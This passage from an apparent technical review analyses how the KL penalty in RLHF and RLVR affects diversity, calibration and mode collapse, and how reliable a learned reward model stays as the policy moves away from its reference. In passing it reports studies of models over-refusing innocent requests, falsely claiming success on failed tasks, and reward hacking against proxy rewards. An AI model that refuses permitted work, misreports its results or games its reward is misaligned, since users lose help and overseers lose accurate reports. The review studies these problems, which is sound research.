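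The SFT model's responses can also be too uniform or too varied. Skobelev and colleagues measure this by *collision probability*, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. When exact matches are too rare, they use the average similarity between responses instead. They then divide the model's value by the value for human responses. The model is too uniform if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

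Before further fine-tuning, three of four instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on social surveys, while the ratios on programming problems ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. As the models learned from more human responses, the ratios moved towards 1 from both sides.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of KL(p || q), where p is the distribution of human responses and q is the model's. The theorem gives little protection unless q is very close to p. At a KL of 0.01 nats the probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, but at 1 nat the bound allows any difference, and the KL can add up to more than 1 nat over the tokens of a long response.

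For diversity, premise 1 is plausible when SFT uses plenty of data from a varied group of people, but it can't be assumed for every SFT model. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect token-level variety and whole-response variety differently. Skobelev and colleagues cite research in which some model families lost the most variety during SFT and others during later preference training. If most of the variety was lost during SFT, the anchor holds the policy to an already narrowed range.

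### Calibrated uncertainty

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. Korbak and colleagues count calibration among the benefits of keeping a full distribution, since calibrated uncertainty makes a model safer to use when errors have serious consequences. There is little direct evidence here that RLHF damages calibration. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review, observes that pretrained models are often well calibrated, and that RLHF models may lose this because their probabilities shift towards the more likely answers.

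The formula for π* gives a reason to expect such a shift, even with an accurate reward. Take an invented class of questions for which the SFT model gives answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. A is right in 70% of cases, B is right in the rest, and nothing in a question reveals which case it is. If a right answer earns 1 point, A earns 0.7 points on average and B earns 0.3. The best policy that can't tell the cases apart then gives A and B in the ratio

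(0.7 / 0.3) · exp( 0.4 / β ).

The policy gives A with probability 78% at β = 1, 84% at β = 0.5 and 99% at β = 0.1, although A is still right only 70% of the time. A larger β reduces this overconfidence, but it remains at every finite β because always giving the likelier answer gets more reward on average than matching the true frequencies. The same is true with RLVR and with a reward model that scores correct answers higher.

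A policy can hedge more in what it writes even as its answer probabilities become more confident. InstructGPT sometimes hedged absurdly. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model probably learned to favour hedging in general.

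### Behaviours taught by demonstration

Demonstrations can also teach habits that the reward ignores. For instance, a model might learn to admit that it has failed, then enter training that rewards only success. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this habit survives, using RLVR with no learned reward model.

The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The team first used SFT to teach the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B to report its failures. They then trained it for 300 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. The reward depended only on solving the problem, and there was no KL penalty. They repeated this training 20 times with different random seeds.

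All 20 runs produced models with similar success rates, between 34% and 49%, but the rate at which the models admitted their failures ranged from 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, close to the SFT model's 68%, with ten runs above the SFT model and ten below. Reinforcement learning made disclosure unpredictable rather than reliably removing it, so a developer who trained only one model could have concluded that RL greatly improved disclosure or that it greatly reduced it.

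Very small differences were enough to cause this. In one test, Feng and colleagues restored the same half-trained model ten times and changed only the randomness of later sampling. The final disclosure rates ranged from 11% to 88%. This was the widest range in eight such tests, and the typical range was much smaller.

The team then tried anchoring to the SFT model in two ways. One applied the penalty to all tokens, and the other only to the tokens of failed responses that followed the required format, with a coefficient of 0.04. Both reduced the variation between runs by similar amounts. Penalising only failures lowered the standard deviation of the disclosure rate from 0.189 to 0.089 and gave a success rate 2.4 percentage points higher than penalising all tokens. Both versions reduced success on Countdown at this size compared with no anchor.

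Part of the improvement came from slower learning, because anchored models had changed less by step 300. When Feng and colleagues compared them with unanchored models at an earlier checkpoint with the same average success, the unanchored standard deviation was 0.139 and the anchored one was still 36% lower. In a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, anchoring lowered the standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.09 over 19 pairs of runs. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and task success rose by about 7 points. The team doesn't treat that gain as evidence that anchoring stops reducing task success in larger models, since it comes from one model and one task.

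This is the best evidence here that a reference policy can protect something the reward leaves out. Penalising only the few tokens around the admission had no detectable effect, while penalising the failed reasoning before it roughly halved the variation. But the model must change that reasoning to get better at the task, so the protection also makes improvement harder.

An anchor stabilises a habit but doesn't necessarily improve it. On Countdown, anchoring barely changed the smaller model's average disclosure rate, and the model still didn't admit roughly a third of its failures. The instability isn't universal, since smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models found no spread of this size.

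A reward can exaggerate a habit, such as refusal, as well as erode it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained to avoid harm that comes to refuse innocent requests. The SFT model might protect helpfulness here by keeping refusals about as frequent as in its demonstrations, if those included enough ordinary help.

### The range also contains bad responses

The case for preserving the SFT model's coverage depends on its behavior being mostly good. But that coverage also includes falsehoods, insults and dull answers, and a policy that preserves the coverage preserves those too. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) traces much of this problem to pretraining, where a model that learns to imitate internet text also learns to reproduce abuse, false claims and sometimes private information. SFT makes such text less likely, but bad demonstrations can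 add new faults. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that even their final models produced toxic text and invented facts without explicit prompting.

Hubinger and colleagues add that breadth can be a fault. Pretraining minimises KL(H || M), where H is the distribution of human text and M is the model's distribution. This penalises the model heavily for giving low probability to text people write, but much less for giving some probability to text no person would write. They suggest that the narrowing seen after RLHF might be desirable for safety, since it could remove some of those outputs.

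The simplest reply is that preserving support doesn't mean preserving frequency. Suppose the SFT model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it two points below everything else. Under π*, its probability falls to 0.14% at β = 1 and to about one in 2.2 million at β = 0.2. The lower rate is negligible for most purposes, though a service that answered ten million such prompts would still give about five harmful responses on average.

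A developer can also use a reference policy without keeping responses that people can identify as bad, by choosing a target distribution that excludes them completely. Korbak and colleagues describe one that gives zero probability to any text containing a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of all other text unchanged.

The difficulty is with faults that the reward model can't detect. If it gives a fluent falsehood and a true answer the same score, π* keeps them in the same proportions as the SFT model, whatever the value of β. A smaller β suppresses detected faults more strongly, but it also gives the reward model's errors more influence.

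Improving the SFT model can help with faults that the reward misses. Skobelev and colleagues found that more human data moved models towards human levels of variety, although a model that imitates people perfectly will also imitate their mistakes. Korbak reports that using human feedback throughout pretraining tends to work better than saving it for fine-tuning. The most successful method trained the model on text labelled with scores for how well it matched human preferences, so the model learned what well-scored text looks like. This improves the prior instead of relying on a later penalty to protect a poor one.

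Clearer demonstrations can also make an anchor less necessary. Feng and colleagues taught a model to begin some responses with "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined when to use the phrase, its frequency after RLVR ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. But if a marker in the prompt showed when to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after 300 steps without a KL penalty.

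Developers may not choose the SFT checkpoint for its coverage. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes through the demonstrations, although the loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first. They continued because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving, and they selected the final checkpoint by its reward-model score. A rising held-out loss means that the model gives less probability, on average, to good human-written answers it wasn't trained on. The checkpoint they chose as the starting point for reinforcement learning may therefore have covered a narrower range of good answers than one from 15 passes earlier.

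## Whether the KL penalty preserves modes

A policy can have a low KL penalty and still lose much of the SFT model's range of responses. The usual penalty, reverse KL or KL(π || π_ref), is the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, averaged over the policy's own responses. It rises when the policy often gives responses that were rare under the reference, but a response the policy stops giving drops out of the average, however common it was before. Losing that response raises the penalty only indirectly, because the freed probability has to go to other responses, which become more likely than they were under the reference.

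Forward KL weights each response by how often the reference gives it:

KL(π_ref || π) = Σ_y π_ref(y) log [ π_ref(y) / π(y) ].

Here a response that the policy has nearly dropped adds a positive term, which grows without limit as the policy's probability for it approaches zero. A response that the reference never gives adds nothing. So reverse KL penalises leaving the reference's range, and forward KL penalises dropping part of it. (Some authors swap the two names, so the formula is the safer guide.)

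### The price of dropping a mode

Suppose a policy keeps only a set S of responses, which together have probability p under the reference, and leaves their relative frequencies alone. Each response in S then has probability π_ref(y)/p, so every ratio inside the logarithm is 1/p and

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_{y∈S} [ π_ref(y)/p ] log(1/p) = −log p.

Of all policies confined to S, the policy just described, π_S, has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this for the case where S is the set of correct answers, and the proof works for any set. The divergence of any policy q confined to S from the reference is −log p plus KL(q || π_S), and the second term can't be negative.

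Discarding half of the reference model's probability mass therefore gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, and discarding all but a thousandth gives 6.9. At β = 0.05, the penalties are 0.035 and 0.35 reward points. Discarding half the mass thus improves the training objective whenever it raises the policy's average reward by more than 0.035 points.

The summarisation policies described earlier ended between 3.8 and 19 nats from their reference. Even a divergence of 3.8 nats is large enough for a policy to keep only one part in 45 of the reference's probability and drop the rest. These policies may not have narrowed that far, since moving probability towards summaries that the SFT model rarely wrote can produce the same divergence. We can't tell which of the two happened from the size of the divergence alone.

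The KL penalty for dropping a mode is smallest when the mode is rare. Dropping a mode with a small reference probability q gives a reverse KL of −log(1 − q), which is roughly q nats. In the geometry example, the SFT model gave the geometric proof 5% of the time, so dropping it gives a reverse KL of 0.051 nats, a penalty of about 0.0025 points at β = 0.05. Forward KL would be infinite. If the policy instead cuts the proof's probability by a factor of a thousand and scales up everything else, reverse KL is still 0.051 nats, while forward KL is 0.30. Cutting it by another factor of a thousand adds 0.35 nats to forward KL and makes almost no change to reverse KL.

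### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that, in reinforcement learning, this difference does not make forward KL the better penalty for diversity. People often infer that it does because they summarise the difference by calling reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

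The labels "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. Suppose the target has two peaks and the model is a single bell curve. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. A more flexible model can match the target exactly, and both divergences are zero at that match.

In RLHF, the reward, the reference, the direction of the KL penalty and β together determine the target distribution, so the policy isn't trained to copy the reference. If the target has one dominant mode, a policy that reaches it will too. The 2026 conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, concludes that under common settings both directions of the KL penalty tend to produce such a target.

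Under reverse KL, π* multiplies the reference's probability ratio between two responses a and b by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β), so a small difference in reward can become an enormous difference in probability when β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference and differ by 0.1 in reward. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the better response is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely under π*. If the reward model was fitted to human comparisons, a gap of 0.1 means that labelers would prefer the better response only about 52.5% of the time, yet π* would almost never produce the other one. At β = 0.05, the better response is 7.4 times as likely, so π* strongly favors it but still produces the other.

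Equally rewarded responses, by contrast, keep the same probability ratio they have under the reference at every β, as A and B do in the running example. In RLVR this applies to all correct answers. If the reference uses one correct method a thousand times as often as another, so does π*, however low β is.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they use a demanding standard, calling a target multimodal only if all its high-reward responses have high probability. By the weaker standard of empirical support, the exact optimum in RLVR loses no correct method, because it never makes one less likely. The penalty reproduces an imbalance already in the reference model.

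When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, one value of β makes two responses equally likely:

β = ( r(b) − r(a) ) / ( log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(b) ).

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on a simulated policy over 100 tokens. One mode had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives β ≈ 0.132 as the point below which the target favours the higher-reward mode over the more common one, and the trained policy switched its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

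A single β can balance one pair of modes but usually not three or more. In the running example, C becomes as likely as A at β ≈ 0.055. At that value, D, the worthless response with the inflated score, is about 3,000 times as likely as either.

### The forward-KL target

With a forward penalty, the policy maximises

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π_ref(y) log [ π_ref(y) / π(y) ].

Add a multiplier Λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

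r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) − Λ = 0, so π(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) ).

Λ must exceed the highest reward, and exactly one such value makes the probabilities sum to one. The derivation assumes that the reference can produce a response with the highest reward. Responses with equal rewards again keep the same probability ratio as under the reference.

This target can concentrate as well. As β shrinks, Λ falls towards the highest reward, so the denominator for the top-scoring response approaches zero and that response takes nearly all the probability. The other responses shrink roughly in proportion to β, whereas under reverse KL they shrink exponentially in 1/β. Using the proxy rewards from the running example:

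| | Reference | Reverse KL, β = 0.2 | Forward KL, β = 0.2 | Reverse KL, β = 0.01 | Forward KL, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.150 | 1 × 10⁻³² | 0.0075 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.268 | 0.075 | 5 × 10⁻³³ | 0.0037 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.146 | 0.028 | 4 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.0014 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.747 | 1.000 | 0.987 |

At β = 0.01, both targets have collapsed by GX-Chen and colleagues' definition. But a thousand samples from the forward-KL target would probably include A, B and C, while no realistic number of samples from the reverse-KL target would include any of them. The "mass-covering" label is therefore partly justified, although the forward penalty guarantees only a small remainder of probability, not a balanced mixture.

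The columns for β = 0.2 show a drawback of forward KL. It gives D 75% of the probability, against 5% with reverse KL. (This isn't a fair comparison, because the same β doesn't mean the same strength in the two directions.) D rises because forward KL hardly changes when the policy makes a one-in-a-thousand response common. It grows only because A, B and C lose probability. A forward penalty therefore does more to keep old modes findable, but less to keep the policy away from responses that the reward model may have scored wrongly.

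GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, following the gradient of this objective does not minimise a forward divergence KL(h || π) from any fixed target h. With a reverse-KL penalty, training does minimise the reverse divergence KL(π || π*). Results about fitting a model by forward KL therefore don't automatically apply to reward maximisation with a forward-KL penalty.

### What the penalty does preserve

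*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to conclude the opposite. It argues that because π* keeps the reference's full support, "the generator cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution." But full support only requires that everything the reference can produce keeps a nonzero probability. The reverse-KL column at β = 0.01 meets that requirement even though A has a probability of 10⁻³².

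A better argument for the penalty applies to RLVR. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective favours fifty correct methods over one, so noise in training can push the policy towards any mixture of them. Dymetman shows that any β above zero makes one mixture optimal, and that as β approaches zero this optimum approaches the reference conditioned on being correct. That limit drops every wrong answer and keeps all the correct ones in their original proportions. Its divergence from the reference is −log p, as derived above, where p is now the reference's chance of being correct, so it is 2.3 nats for a reference that is right 10% of the time.

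Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, study this in a small planning problem, where a plan is a path through a graph and a program checks whether it is valid. They train a one-layer transformer on random paths by SFT, then reward it for each valid path between a given start and goal. They show that without a KL penalty, the chance of a wrong path on the training pairs falls to zero, but the variety of correct paths also keeps falling, even after training accuracy reaches 100%. In their analysis, a KL penalty preserves diversity and helps the model generalise if the base model is reasonably capable, though it sometimes lowers accuracy.

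Dymetman's formula for the target's accuracy shows where such a cost would fall at the exact optimum:

accuracy = p e^(1/β) / ( 1 − p + p e^(1/β) ).

At β = 0.1, accuracy rises to 99.96% on a prompt that the reference answers correctly 10% of the time, but only to 2.2% on one that it answers correctly once in a million samples. The same β can therefore do little harm on easy prompts but severely limit accuracy on hard ones. Dymetman suggests choosing a target accuracy and calculating β from it. For a target of 90%, β should be about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

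### When training misses the target

The analysis so far applies to policies that reach the target. A real language model may be unable to represent that target, and Dymetman argues that this can cause collapse even with binary rewards, where the target keeps every correct answer.

The argument starts from a comparison of two policies, π₁ and π₂, with accuracies μ₁ and μ₂:

J(π₂) − J(π₁) = (μ₂ − μ₁) − β [ KL(π₂ || π_ref) − KL(π₁ || π_ref) ].

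As β shrinks, so does the second term, and the more accurate policy eventually scores higher, however small its advantage. Dymetman gives an example with five responses, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and nearly matches the ideal mixture of correct answers, while another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The example's numbers imply that the narrower policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064.

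This wouldn't matter if the model could represent the ideal mixture, which is perfectly accurate and beats both. But a model that writes one token at a time can easily memorise one correct answer, while it has to coordinate every token choice to spread its probability over all correct answers in the right proportions. For some simple checks, no such model can match those proportions exactly.

Dymetman's experiment uses sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The reference can condition each token on all earlier ones, but the trained policy conditions the third token only on the second. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on a single sequence, and at β = 0.05 more than 99%.

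The limits of the model explain only part of this collapse, the fall from nine sequences to three. A policy that sees only the second token when it chooses the third can always be correct only if each second token follows a single first token, which allows at most three sequences. These limits don't explain the fall from three to one. A policy that picks its first token at random and repeats it twice is also always correct, and its KL penalty is lower because it keeps more of the reference's range. Gradient ascent must therefore have settled on a solution that scored worse on the objective it was maximizing.

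Dymetman reports a similar problem in a policy that can represent the target. When β was small, the policy still collapsed because the steep early gain in accuracy drew it towards one answer. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. This suggests that developers could begin with a strong penalty and gradually weaken it. However, the evidence comes from a toy example with 27 sequences, and Dymetman describes the general claim as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

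GX-Chen and colleagues observed something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it to output 1 or 2 at random, and a program gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. Since the rewards were equal, the exact optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that settled on 2 would have ended up favoring the number that the optimum makes less likely. The team presents the experiment as support for its account of the target distribution, but such complete collapse looks more like a failure to reach the target.

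### The penalty in the code

Training code may also apply a different penalty from the one in the paper that describes it. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) trace this problem to the common shortcut of adding a sample-based estimate of KL(π || π_ref) to the loss and letting the software differentiate it. The divergence depends on the policy through both the ratio inside the logarithm and which responses the policy samples, but differentiating the estimate on samples already drawn captures only the first dependence.

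The most widely used formula, often called k3, is

k3(y) = log [ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1.

Averaged over the policy's own samples, k3 equals KL(π || π_ref), and it is less noisy than the plain log-ratio. Its gradient on a fixed sample is

( 1 − π_ref(y)/π(y) ) ∇ log π(y).

Averaging this over samples from π removes the first part, because ∇ log π(y) always has mean zero under π. In the second part, π(y) cancels, leaving −Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇ log π(y), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref || π). So code that appears to apply reverse KL applies forward KL on average, provided the samples come from the current policy.

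Tang and Munos find this pattern in the published pseudocode for GRPO, the method behind much of RLVR, and name the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct among projects that such mistakes might affect. In their small simulations, a policy trained with the k3 loss converged to the forward-KL target β π_ref/(Λ − r) instead of π*. If the four responses in the running example were single tokens, a policy trained this way would give D 75% of the probability at β = 0.2, when the developer expected 5%.

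Differentiating the plain log-ratio instead gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect, and in one simulation the divergence drifted upwards. Half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence, but differentiating it gives the correct gradient. The older method, which subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward, also gives the correct gradient if the penalty for the whole response multiplies the gradient of the whole response's log-probability.

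Many implementations apply the KL loss separately at each token, which ignores how an early token changes the penalties on later ones. With k3, the average gradient then compares the two models' next-token probabilities after prefixes sampled from the policy, whereas true forward KL would use prefixes sampled from the reference. Tang and Munos point out that this gradient isn't a full or partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

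The k3 gradient gives forward KL, which penalises dropped modes, but it is estimated only from the policy's samples. Suppose the geometric proof has fallen from 5% to one in a million. The k3 gradient gives it a weight of about 50,000 when it appears, which makes the average correct, but it appears only about once in a million samples. A run the size of the summarisation project's, with a million episodes spread over many prompts, might never sample it. Until one does, the updates push down responses that have become too common, and nothing directs the freed probability towards the missing proof.

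Reverse KL has the same weakness, because the policy would receive the reward bonus for the missing geometric proof only after producing it. The bonus would be substantial, about half a point at β = 0.05. Computing the divergence exactly over the whole vocabulary at each step would help only if the policy still reached the point where the two proofs split. Sampling from the reference avoids the problem, since one sample in twenty would contain the geometric proof.

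### Rescaling the reward

Weakening the penalty isn't a reliable fix. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR, reviews attempts to remove, relax or replace the reverse-KL penalty. These changes can improve pass@k, but they often make training unstable, with reward hacking or worse single-sample accuracy. Two recent methods change the reward instead.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold τ for a good response, and the program finds the good response z that is most likely under the reference. Every response y that meets the threshold then receives the reward

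r(z) + β [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ].

Rare good responses get a bonus that exactly offsets their rarity. Substituting this reward into π* cancels π_ref(y), so all responses above the threshold have equal probability under the new target. Rewards below the threshold stay the same. In practice, MARA chooses z from each batch of samples, so it can boost a rare response only when the policy produces it.

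With MARA, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also used MARA to train the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on real chat prompts with a learned reward model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.88 with RLOO, the baseline closest to MARA, 4.14 with MARA and a reverse-KL penalty, and 4.62 with MARA and a forward-KL penalty. Scores from a second reward model, not used in training, were 1.28, 1.45 and 1.60 in the same order. The standard errors on the diversity counts were about 0.25, so the reverse-KL gain could be noise. A measure of semantic diversity didn't improve and stayed below that of the untrained model.

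Inverse probability scaling divides a response's reward by how often its outcome occurs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) motivates it by analysing training on expected reward alone. The pressure on an outcome is its probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average, so the more common of two equally good outcomes gets the larger push and pulls further ahead. Sinha and colleagues say this also holds with KL regularisation, but their equation contains no KL term. With a KL term, the exact optimum keeps the relative probabilities of equally good outcomes the same as in the reference model, so a penalty can do more than delay the collapse.

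Suppose that in a group of 16 samples, 12 give one correct answer and four give another. The correction multiplies the reward for each of the 12 by 16/12 and for each of the four by 16/4, so each answer contributes a total of 16 points. Without a KL term, a stable solution of the new objective gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known list of valid answers and a program can count how many the model finds. All the methods they compared kept a KL penalty towards the pretrained model.

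| Share of valid answers found | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, and the GRPO column is evidence that an ordinary KL penalty can leave most valid answers unfound. But the method is sensitive to its settings. On causal graphs, the share ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% as the team varied the group size and the cap on the scaling. The method also requires outcomes that repeat, because if every response in a group is different text, all have the same frequency and the scaling doesn't change their relative rewards.

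Both teams also compared their methods with an established one, REINVENT, on designing drug-like molecules, which a program scores. MARA's gains were modest. In one comparison, it found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules and REINVENT found 6,569. Sinha and colleagues report much larger gains, including a task called ALL-AMIDE on which their method found 1,478 molecules and REINVENT found 1. However, in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, REINVENT found 5,433 molecules on a task with the same name at the same threshold, and needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find the first hundred. Sinha and colleagues allowed 5,000 evaluations, so the size of the budget can't explain why REINVENT found only one molecule. Their baseline may have been unusually weak.

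Rescaling is easier to justify with a reliable checker than with a learned reward model. In the running example with a threshold of 0.7, MARA would treat all four responses as good and give each 25%. D's share would rise from 5% to 25% at β = 0.2 but fall from 72% to 25% at β = 0.1, because MARA ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold. Inverse probability scaling without a penalty would give D 41%. Adding one point to every score would lower this to 32% without changing the reward model's predicted preferences. MARA also gives every good response the same probability, however it is worded, so it removes the reference's preference for fluent answers over awkward ones unless the reward model distinguishes between them.

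## The range in which the reward model is reliable

The second standard reason for the KL penalty is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, so its error is small on average over responses like those in the set. Training doesn't limit its error on any single response, and a response that labelers almost never saw can get a badly wrong score without changing the average much. A policy that mostly writes familiar kinds of response should therefore get mostly accurate scores.

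Since this argument has little force in RLVR, the results below concern rewards learned from preferences unless noted otherwise.

### The source of the comparisons

The KL penalty measures distance from π_ref, but a reward model is accurate near the distribution its comparisons came from, usually written μ. The argument therefore holds only if π_ref resembles μ.

Theorems often assume that the reference model, π_ref, wrote the responses in the comparison data, but in the summarisation project few of the comparisons involved the final reference model. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues pointed out two further sources of mismatch. Developers often use existing comparisons, and even when π_ref writes the responses, a finite dataset will probably miss the ones it rarely gives.

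Suppose the comparisons in the running example came from an older model that gave C, the best response, once in a thousand samples, while the SFT model gives it 9.9% of the time. A policy identical to the SFT model would incur no KL penalty, yet about a tenth of its responses would be C, which labelers had hardly seen.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that even with unlimited comparisons, the fitted reward model can depend on μ, the policy that wrote the responses. They liken its scores to chess players' Elo ratings, which depend on the opponents each player has faced. The dependence on μ disappears for responses that μ covers if human preferences exactly follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has one true score and the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. If preferences don't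 follow this model, for instance because groups of people rank the same responses differently, the best-fitting scores can change with the mix of responses, even for responses that are common in every mix.

### The change-of-distribution bound

If μ does equal π_ref, a short calculation limits how much the reward model's error can grow as the policy moves. Fix a prompt, write r* for the true reward, and let e(y) = |r(y) − r*(y)| be the size of the error on response y. The expected error under the policy is

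E_π[e] = Σ_y π_ref(y) · [ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] · e(y).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of a product by the product of two root sums of squares:

E_π[e] ≤ sqrt( Σ_y π(y)²/π_ref(y) ) · sqrt( Σ_y π_ref(y) e(y)² ).

The second factor is the root-mean-square error under π_ref, which is the kind of error that a good fit to the comparisons keeps small. The first depends only on how far the policy has moved. It equals sqrt(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence:

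χ²(π || π_ref) = Σ_y ( π(y) − π_ref(y) )² / π_ref(y).

(Some papers halve this quantity, and the factor then becomes sqrt(1 + 2χ²).)

In the running example, the reward model is exactly right about A and B, 0.2 too low on C and 1.5 too high on D. Its root-mean-square error under the reference is 0.079. For the target distribution π*, the bound gives:

| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
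| χ² from the reference | 0 | 0.002 | 2.3 | 515 |
| Bound on the expected error | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.14 | 1.79 |
| Actual expected error | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

At β = 0.2 the bound is fairly tight. At β = 0.1 it is uninformative because it exceeds 1.5, the largest error on any response, although the real error is also very large.

The bound is exact when the errors are proportional to π(y)/π_ref(y), meaning the reward model is most wrong about the responses whose probability has risen most. Training against a learned reward pushes toward this case, because it makes responses with inflated scores more likely.

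An error that is the same for every response to a prompt does no harm, since it doesn't change which responses the policy prefers. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, remove it from the bound. Let the proxy gain be the policy's improvement over the reference in average proxy reward, and the true gain its improvement in average true reward. Then

| proxy gain − true gain | ≤ σ_e · sqrt( χ²(π || π_ref) ),

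where σ_e is the standard deviation of the signed error r − r* under the reference. This bound is zero if the policy hasn't moved, and no smaller bound holds for every error with the same spread. At β = 0.2 in the running example, it allows a gap of 0.12, and the real gap is 0.06.

Bakshi and Bose also show that no movement away from the reference is safe if σ_e is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores under the reference, because an error of that size could cancel any apparent gain. In the running example, σ_e is 0.077 and the standard deviation of the scores is 0.039. A developer who knew only these numbers and the scores could not guarantee an improvement from any policy, however close to the SFT model.

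A reward model can be accurate on held-out comparisons and still mislead a policy or planner that optimizes against it. In Bakshi and Bose's simulated robot tasks, a planner searched near the actions of an imitation-trained policy for plans that a preference-trained reward model scored highly. Searching harder cut the true return by up to 76%, while the reward model's held-out accuracy stayed between 0.75 and 0.97. Held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training data, so they mostly test the reward model on behavior similar to the initial policy's.

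### What a KL limit allows

The bound uses χ², but the usual penalty uses KL. The two are related by an inequality that points the wrong way for the defence of the penalty:

1 + χ²(π || π_ref) ≥ exp( KL(π || π_ref) ).

By Jensen's inequality, 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL), because KL is the average of the log ratio under π and 1 + χ² is the average of the ratio. A known KL therefore gives a lower bound on the factor sqrt(1 + χ²), but no useful upper bound. For the three summarisation policies described earlier, the factor was at least 6.7, 110 and 13,000 as β fell. For the third, the reward model's root-mean-square error would have to be less than a ten-thousandth of a point for the bound to guarantee an expected error of at most about one point. Any reliability this far from the reference model has to come from the reward model's ability to generalise, which the bound does not take into account.

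The difference between KL and χ² is greatest for rare responses. Suppose the reference gives a response with probability δ, and a policy raises this to p. The policy moves least, by either measure, if it scales down all other responses equally. The divergences are then

KL = p log(p/δ) + (1 − p) log[ (1 − p)/(1 − δ) ],

χ² = (p − δ)² / ( δ(1 − δ) ).

Setting each to 1 gives the highest probability that the response can reach:

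| Probability under the reference | Highest probability with KL ≤ 1 | Highest probability with χ² ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 22% | 3.3% |
| One in a million | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| One in a billion | 5.9% | 0.003% |

Under the KL limit, making the response a million times rarer in the reference model reduces the highest probability the policy can give it only from 22% to 5.9%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that, for any fixed budget, as the response's reference probability δ shrinks, this maximum falls in proportion to 1/log(1/δ) under KL(π || π_ref), which Russo calls "forward" KL, and in proportion to sqrt(δ) under χ². The proof concerns one rare action alongside at least two others that are equally likely. The paper studies a binary signal of success, but the rates also apply to a learned reward because they depend only on the probabilities.

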